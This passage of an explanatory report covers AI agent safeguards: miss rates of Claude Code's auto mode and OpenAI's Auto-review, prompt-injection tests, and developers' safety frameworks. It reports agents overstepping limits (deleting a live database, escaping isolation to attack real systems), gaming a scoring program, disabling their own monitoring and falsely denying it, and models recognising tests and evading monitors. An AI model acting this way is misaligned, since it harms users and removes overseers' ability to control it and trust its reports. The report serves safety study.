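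The check did worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's March test used 52 cases in which Claude had taken, or tried to take, a dangerous step beyond its instructions, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. The agent had made the same kind of error when it misjudged what the user would permit.

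The sample may also leave out some of the worst cases, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. An action that looked acceptable to the agent, the employee and everyone who later reviewed the session could not have been among the 52.

### Outside tests

Two outside organisations tested the check for Anthropic before it became the default. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

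The second organisation, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the success rate probably below about one in 240. If repeating a scenario adds little information, the limit based on the 72 scenarios is only about one in 24. The result also provides little evidence of how well the check works, since fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against the latest Claude models without it.

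An independent test gave a much worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) tested the March version on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. It missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that authorisation. Ordinary requests are usually clearer, and Anthropic has changed the check since then, so the 81% figure is not an estimate of how often it fails in daily use. But people do give vague instructions, and that is when agents are most likely to misjudge what they are allowed to do.

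| Test of Claude Code's check | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases, March 2026 | 17% |
| Deliberately unclear tasks, April 2026 (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after Anthropic's changes | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, August 2026 | 11% |

The check's miss rate depends on the kind of danger and how clearly the user has given permission, so users need to know which of these tests most resembles their own work.

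Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He planned to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, because the most advanced models had proved so good at finding ways through firewalls.

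### OpenAI's version inside a sandbox

OpenAI released a similar check for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files it can change and on its network access. When Codex requests an action outside those limits, a separate agent approves or refuses it instead of a person. OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same.

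Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

The sandbox is more dependable than the reviewer. If it blocks network access, the agent can't send a secret to a stranger unless the reviewer makes an exception. The reviewer relies on judgement, and in OpenAI's tests it caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. OpenAI's own testers also misled it into approving some commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and can't be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

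In Trajectory Labs' test, 5.83% of prompt injection attempts succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when Codex had full access and no reviewer. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic paid for the test and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

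Claude Code has a sandbox too, but users have to set it up, and Anthropic describes it as safe but high-maintenance. Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. A sandbox can also reduce approval fatigue, because actions inside it need no prompt. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that automatically approving sandboxed commands cut the number of prompts by 84%. Someone who previously saw 100 prompts would then see 16, and could spend about six times as long on each.

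OpenAI (2026) says that on its own staff's computers it also restricts which network destinations agents can reach, blocks or requires approval for particular dangerous commands, and keeps central logs of what each agent did and who or what approved it. Employees can't override the settings that administrators enforce. The company can count refused requests, like an interlock's trips, to see how often its agents try to do something they shouldn't. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

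### When the only safeguard was an instruction

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to make more changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a press report of the incident to show that agents may silently change or delete files.

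In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" on her email. According to Yan, the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She had to go to the computer it was running on to end the process.

Lemkin and Yue had both told their agents to get human approval, but nothing outside the agents enforced this. Neither instruction was an independent safeguard by HSE's definition, because it could work only if the agent followed it. The Therac-25's turntable check had the same weakness, since it was part of the program it was supposed to guard. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a development database can't delete live data even if it ignores its instructions.

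*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. (YOLO, short for "you only live once", is a common nickname for running an agent without approvals.) Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. These counts don't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report. But the 31 unclear prompts show that restoring manual approval would not have been enough, because users can't make an informed decision about a command without knowing its effect.

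### Keeping people able to intervene

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent gradually makes people worse at supervising it. The agent does the work, so the user gets less practice, loses track of what is happening, and is poorly prepared when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on research about several kinds of AI use, but it does not measure how quickly programmers lose the ability to supervise agents. The colonoscopy studies show that a loss of skill can be hard to confirm.

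They also describe how approvals from tired users could make later models worse. Developers often train models on signs of user satisfaction. If they count an approval as a success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim and confident summaries that discourage questions. Users would then check even less, and their approvals would become even less reliable as evidence that the agent had acted correctly. Developers can avoid this by comparing approvals with a separate measure of whether the action was right.

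One of their proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's work and record whether the user catches them. This is a proof test for a human safeguard, and Anthropic did much the same thing once in its study, with paid testers. A company that did it regularly with its own programmers could measure their miss rate instead of assuming one. It could also give people a break or move them to other work when they began to miss too many errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

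They also propose letting the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole, and using automated checks for matters that don't need human judgement. Auto mode fits this approach if people use the time they save on routine prompts to review important decisions. Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. If nobody has more time to review them, the extra changes could shift fatigue from approving prompts to reviewing code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers already agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

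The security researcher Johann Rehberger gave a different warning in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), which borrows Vaughan's term for NASA's acceptance of the O-ring problem. According to Willison (2025), Rehberger worries that organisations that get away with relaxing their safety rules start to make that attitude part of their culture. Companies let agents act on untrusted material and, when no attack succeeds, take that as evidence of security.

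This describes the users who bypassed all checks better than it describes Anthropic's decision. Their uneventful sessions could not show how the agent would behave when it met a hidden attack or misunderstood a request. Anthropic planted dangerous commands and counted how many the check missed, so it did not have to rely on a clean record. Rehberger's warning may apply more to what users do next. If they rarely see the check block anything, they may start giving their agents access to more valuable systems, where the same 11% miss rate would do more damage.

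### Beyond programming

Anthropic announced on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. The company said it had used the findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products. But the figures it had published, including the 89%, were only for Claude Code.

Programming is an unusually low-risk field for testing such a check because programmers can run the code, compare it with the previous version and often undo a change. By contrast, nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it, and a user without technical training may not notice that an agent has shared the wrong file. At Garner Health, a health technology company, an engineering manager who uses auto mode in every session has set it not to approve messages to other people.

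Human approval may be weak in these apps too. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action still allowed about 40% of the improper ones, so an automatic check could well do better. Yan also let some participants set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the improper actions when the prompts appeared, and blocked fewer than either of the other groups. Anthropic could test whether auto mode does better with such users by repeating its planted-command test with emails, purchases and shared documents, and with people who are not professional testers.

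## AI developers: outside checks on their own models

Users of Claude Code can decide how closely to supervise its agent. The companies that build the most capable AI models make a similar decision in their own laboratories, where agents write research code and help build the next model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a framework for managing severe risks. All three frameworks leave it mainly to the company to judge how much protection is enough, and they describe conditions under which it may relax a safeguard. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real targets during tests, which makes it harder to argue that a model's good behaviour so far counts as one of those conditions.

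### The checks a developer could relax

| Check | What it can stop | How a developer might relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation during tests | An agent reaching real systems | Give the agent internet access |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Sabotage or theft while staff use the model | Monitor only a sample of the agents' work |
| Human review of AI-written research code | A hidden flaw in the code that trains or tests the next model | Let another model approve the code |
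| Outside evaluation before release | The release of a model with a danger its developer missed | Skip it for updates to a model that has already passed |
| Government access before release | A release that officials consider a threat to security | Send officials test results instead of the model |

These checks take time and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. At that rate, a company that turned off its monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same machines.

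Relaxing a check inside the laboratory can also weaken later checks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) points out that AI systems widely used at an AI company could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence staff use to judge whether those systems are safe. This would be a common-cause failure, because one untrustworthy model could damage both the next model and the tests meant to catch its faults.

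### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its models' risks and the safeguards around them. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. Anthropic has to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, but generally only in a later Risk Report. It could therefore loosen a safeguard and tell the public months later, although it says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

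Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the published version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions, or if a trust that helps govern the company demands a review. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so executives can approve it before any reviewer has finished reading. In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed an internal check, promising to show the full report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. The company gave secrecy as the reason, not trust in its models.

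OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) asks staff to choose a measure of effectiveness and a pass mark for each safeguard, and the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the framework commits the company to little because it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. Outside testing takes place if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but Constantin reports that the company was rewriting it by August.

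Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the most explicit about trust. It allows weaker protection if a model's record or "propensities" (how it tends to behave) suggest that trouble is unlikely. One clause covers models so stealthy and aware of their situation that, without extra protection, Google can't rule out that they will undermine human control. Google may accept the risk from such a model without adding safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. For more advanced models, which can greatly speed up or automate AI research, Google also requires a safety case.

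Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new lower thresholds but says the governance section is thin and the framework still depends on internal judgement. Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is young.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

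All three companies also consider what their competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

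According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protection in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay only if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, or if all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained the risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations.

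When the danger is misuse, an AI developer can reasonably consider a rival's weak safeguards in deciding on its own. A criminal who can already get help from the rival's unprotected model gains little from a second one, so strict protection on the second model prevents less harm. But this reasoning fails when the danger comes from the model itself. The fact that a rival's agents might sabotage the rival's systems does not make a company's own agents less likely to sabotage its own, and the two risks add up.

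Google's framework reflects this difference. It lists the safeguards on other companies' models as a factor in judging misuse, but not in judging misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Rivals' practice can still influence how securely Google stores any model. OpenAI's clause does not distinguish between misuse and misalignment, and it covers every kind of ability its framework tracks, including a model's ability to improve AI systems. OpenAI would have to rely on the condition about overall risk to prevent a bad decision there.

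### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that nobody had told them to attack.

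Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents' behaviour, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test, then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept it. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

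OpenAI had deliberately weakened one barrier, the models' own safeguards, and the isolation that should have made this safe failed. Tests of single agents can also understate the risk from a group. If such tests had found that one agent in 1,000 would attack an outside company, one or two attackers would be expected among 1,200 agents acting independently. But these agents could share what they learned, so a single discovery was enough to involve hundreds.

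Early coverage by The Decoder said the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. It also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined had false contents. A developer who wants to judge agents by their record needs a log the agents can't alter, just as a log of an interlock's trips is useful partly because the machine can't rewrite it. METR has urged companies to log every incident systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Even before July, it had documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies.

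In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but had no explanation it found satisfactory. The missing barrier was restricted access. If an agent can change its own monitoring, that monitoring is not independent by HSE's definition, however well it detects problems. The false denial is also a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work.

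In another incident in July, an outside evaluator, the UK government's AI Security Institute, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's report on the case, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The testers had left the model connected to the internet, so the incident did not involve a failure of isolation.

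The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model did not attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so a developer who judged it by its stated values would have expected better behaviour than the institute saw.

None of this shows how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because nobody has published how many comparable sessions ended without trouble. Both attacks in July also happened with some safeguards deliberately turned down. This is a legitimate way to test, because a working safeguard hides the model's faults, but another barrier then has to hold in its place. OpenAI has since strengthened its barriers. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to *OpenAI proposes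 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxes during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protection once the public can use it.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A safety case for an AI model can rest on three kinds of argument, and OpenAI's framework gives examples of each.

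- **The model can't do the harm.** For instance, it may be unable to carry out a long task without help.
- **Outside safeguards would stop it.** Monitors would catch a harmful action in time, or the model lacks the permissions to take one.
- **The model can be trusted.** It has the ability and the opportunity to do harm, but its training has made it follow human values or its instructions reliably enough that it won't.

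A model's inability to cause serious harm can justify doing without a safeguard, but that justification tends not to last. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far kept them from posing severe risks. Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its most dangerous category for hacking, so it needed stronger safeguards.

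An argument from outside safeguards can't justify removing those safeguards. In the formula for harm per use, it depends on both q, the safeguard's failure rate, and β, the share of errors that also defeat the safeguard, being small. Removing the safeguard leaves only p, the rate at which the model does something dangerous. For a model capable of serious harm, only an argument from trust addresses p, so only that argument can support removing the safeguards.

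In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic expects the safety case for a model in a sensitive position to combine restrictions, monitoring, tests of ability and evidence about the model's propensities, rather than rely on trust alone. Once models can automate AI research, it wants developers to consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. Such manipulation would make it hardest to show that a model can be trusted at the point when dropping human checks would save the most money.

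OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

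### Tests that a model can recognise

The most direct evidence that a model is trustworthy comes from tests that give it a chance to misbehave and record what it does. These tests are much less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document it published with the model in November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

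Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that a share s of the tests go unrecognised. If it passes n tests without a failure, the rule of three applies only to the unrecognised ones, so the 95% upper limit on its true rate of misbehaviour is

3 / (n × s)

| Tests the model recognises | Upper limit after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 1 in 500 |
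| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| All | No limit |

Recognising tests can also make a new model look better than the old one when its behaviour hasn't improved. If an old model misbehaves in 2.5% of real situations but behaves well in the 20% of tests it recognises, it will misbehave in 2% of all tests. A new model with the same real rate that recognises 60% of tests will misbehave in only 1% of all tests, and its developer may conclude that training has halved the problem. The UK AI Security Institute had this difficulty when it replayed its July scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the attack rate alone can't show how much.

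Developers can't just discard the tests that a model says are tests, because it may recognise others without saying so. Recognising a test also doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. A model that thinks nothing is real might take more risks, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. OpenAI's framework covers a related problem, in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use. If staff can't overcome this, they must assume a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do. An equally cautious estimate of how often it would misbehave could be very high, because if the model recognises every test, the results set no upper limit on that rate.

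### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity instead of its answers. It is useful partly because it checks the model in a different way from behavioural tests. A model that has learned to give reassuring answers may still produce internal signals that a separate tool can detect. If such a tool could detect a plan to deceive someone, the model could no longer hide the plan just by behaving well in a test.

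Anthropic uses interpretability tools in some of its product monitors. But Jack Lindsey, of the company's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has found it hard to explain completely how a model works, and is prioritising work that can improve safety within 18 months. The tools can therefore supplement other safeguards, but don't yet justify removing any of them.

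A developer could measure how well auditing tools work by training a model to have a known hidden flaw and asking a separate team to find it. Anthropic plans something similar, as its policy calls for adversarial tests of its auditing methods. If auditors found 45 of 50 planted flaws, their estimated miss rate would be 10%, but that estimate would apply only to the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought to plant.

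### Records that start again with each model

Operating experience builds up much faster for AI agents than for reactors or aircraft. If a company's agents completed 100,000 tasks a day, they would reach three million in a month. If none of those tasks involved sabotage, the rule of three would put the rate of sabotage below one in a million tasks.

Such a record is usually weak for reasons other than the number of tasks. The same formula applies, where s is now the share of sabotage that the company would notice. If monitors caught only one case in ten, the limit would rise to one in 100,000. Most of the tasks would also be routine, and a month of fixing minor bugs is little evidence of how a model would behave if it controlled its successor's training. Above all, a new model is different software, so it fails the first condition for a proven-in-use argument.

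Google and OpenAI both extend some of their trust in one version of a model to the next. Google repeats its full assessment for a later version only if the model has gained meaningful ability and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. OpenAI ordinarily requires no new safety measures for a model adapted from one below its danger threshold, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. This is sensible for small updates, since repeating every test would leave less time for thorough ones. But both rules depend mainly on changes in what the model can do, and further training could also change what it tends to do without changing its ability scores.

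### Whether safer models make systems less safe

*The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay by an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that work on making models well-behaved can backfire, because when a company shows its chatbot refusing to write malicious code, other developers take this as permission to leave out security controls. The essay compares a model to a bank teller who follows every rule but still helps a fraudster, because the teller sees only one transaction. Banks catch such frauds with limits, alarms and audits that don't depend on the teller's judgement. The essay recommends the same approach for AI: strict limits on data access, separate agents for separate jobs, and only the outside connections the task requires.

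The essay gives no figures for how often developers skip controls in this way, so its warning is plausible but not backed by measurement. But its technical advice is sound, and the incidents of 2026 support it. Restricting what OpenAI's agents could change would have protected the monitoring whether the agents misunderstood their instructions or meant to escape supervision.

There is also a good case for removing some checks. A check uses staff time and computing power that could go to a better one, and a tired reviewer may provide little protection, as Anthropic found when its automated check blocked far more planted commands than people did. Checks can also be too frequent. In 2024 Anthropic changed the interval that triggered a full assessment of a model from three months' worth of improvements to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

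These are mostly arguments for replacing a weak check with a stronger one, and a developer can test this by planting errors and comparing how many of them each check catches. They don't show that a model can safely work without any outside check. Human review of AI-written research code is a likely candidate for replacement as the amount of code grows. But if the replacement is another copy of the model that wrote the code, the developer also has to measure how often both make the same mistake.

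### Outside testing by law

The frameworks are largely voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the US government make some checks compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the proposed law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development overall. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, giving people time to find its faults before they affect its successor.

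Amodei considers a general pause neither possible nor desirable. Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan without waiting for a law. Nolan (2026) reported the first of these steps in September, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and the evaluators have since started work. Amodei wants them to have much the same access as employees, which would let them see how a company uses its models internally. Evaluators who receive only a finished model can't see this.

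David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. A large company can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than a small rival, and a company that already has them would gain if everyone else had to pay for them too. Amodei (2026) wrote in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

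The waiting period fits the accusation less well, because it would slow the companies with the strongest models most. Anthropic's policy also says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A possible benefit to Anthropic doesn't show whether outside evaluators would catch dangers that a developer had missed, but it is a good reason to look closely at who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what they may publish. The FAA left many approvals on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff, some of whom apparently came under undue pressure. An outsider who works in a company's offices for years could become dependent on it in a similar way.

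Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers address part of this problem. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, its success should not depend entirely on work for AI companies, and it may publish criticism as long as it protects confidential information. METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI. But Anthropic still selects its reviewers, with the trust's approval. A law could give that choice to someone else.

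By December OpenAI had proposed shared rules of its own that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with the limits loosening as confidence in safety grew. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has left open where the first threshold should be and what a developer would have to show to pass it.
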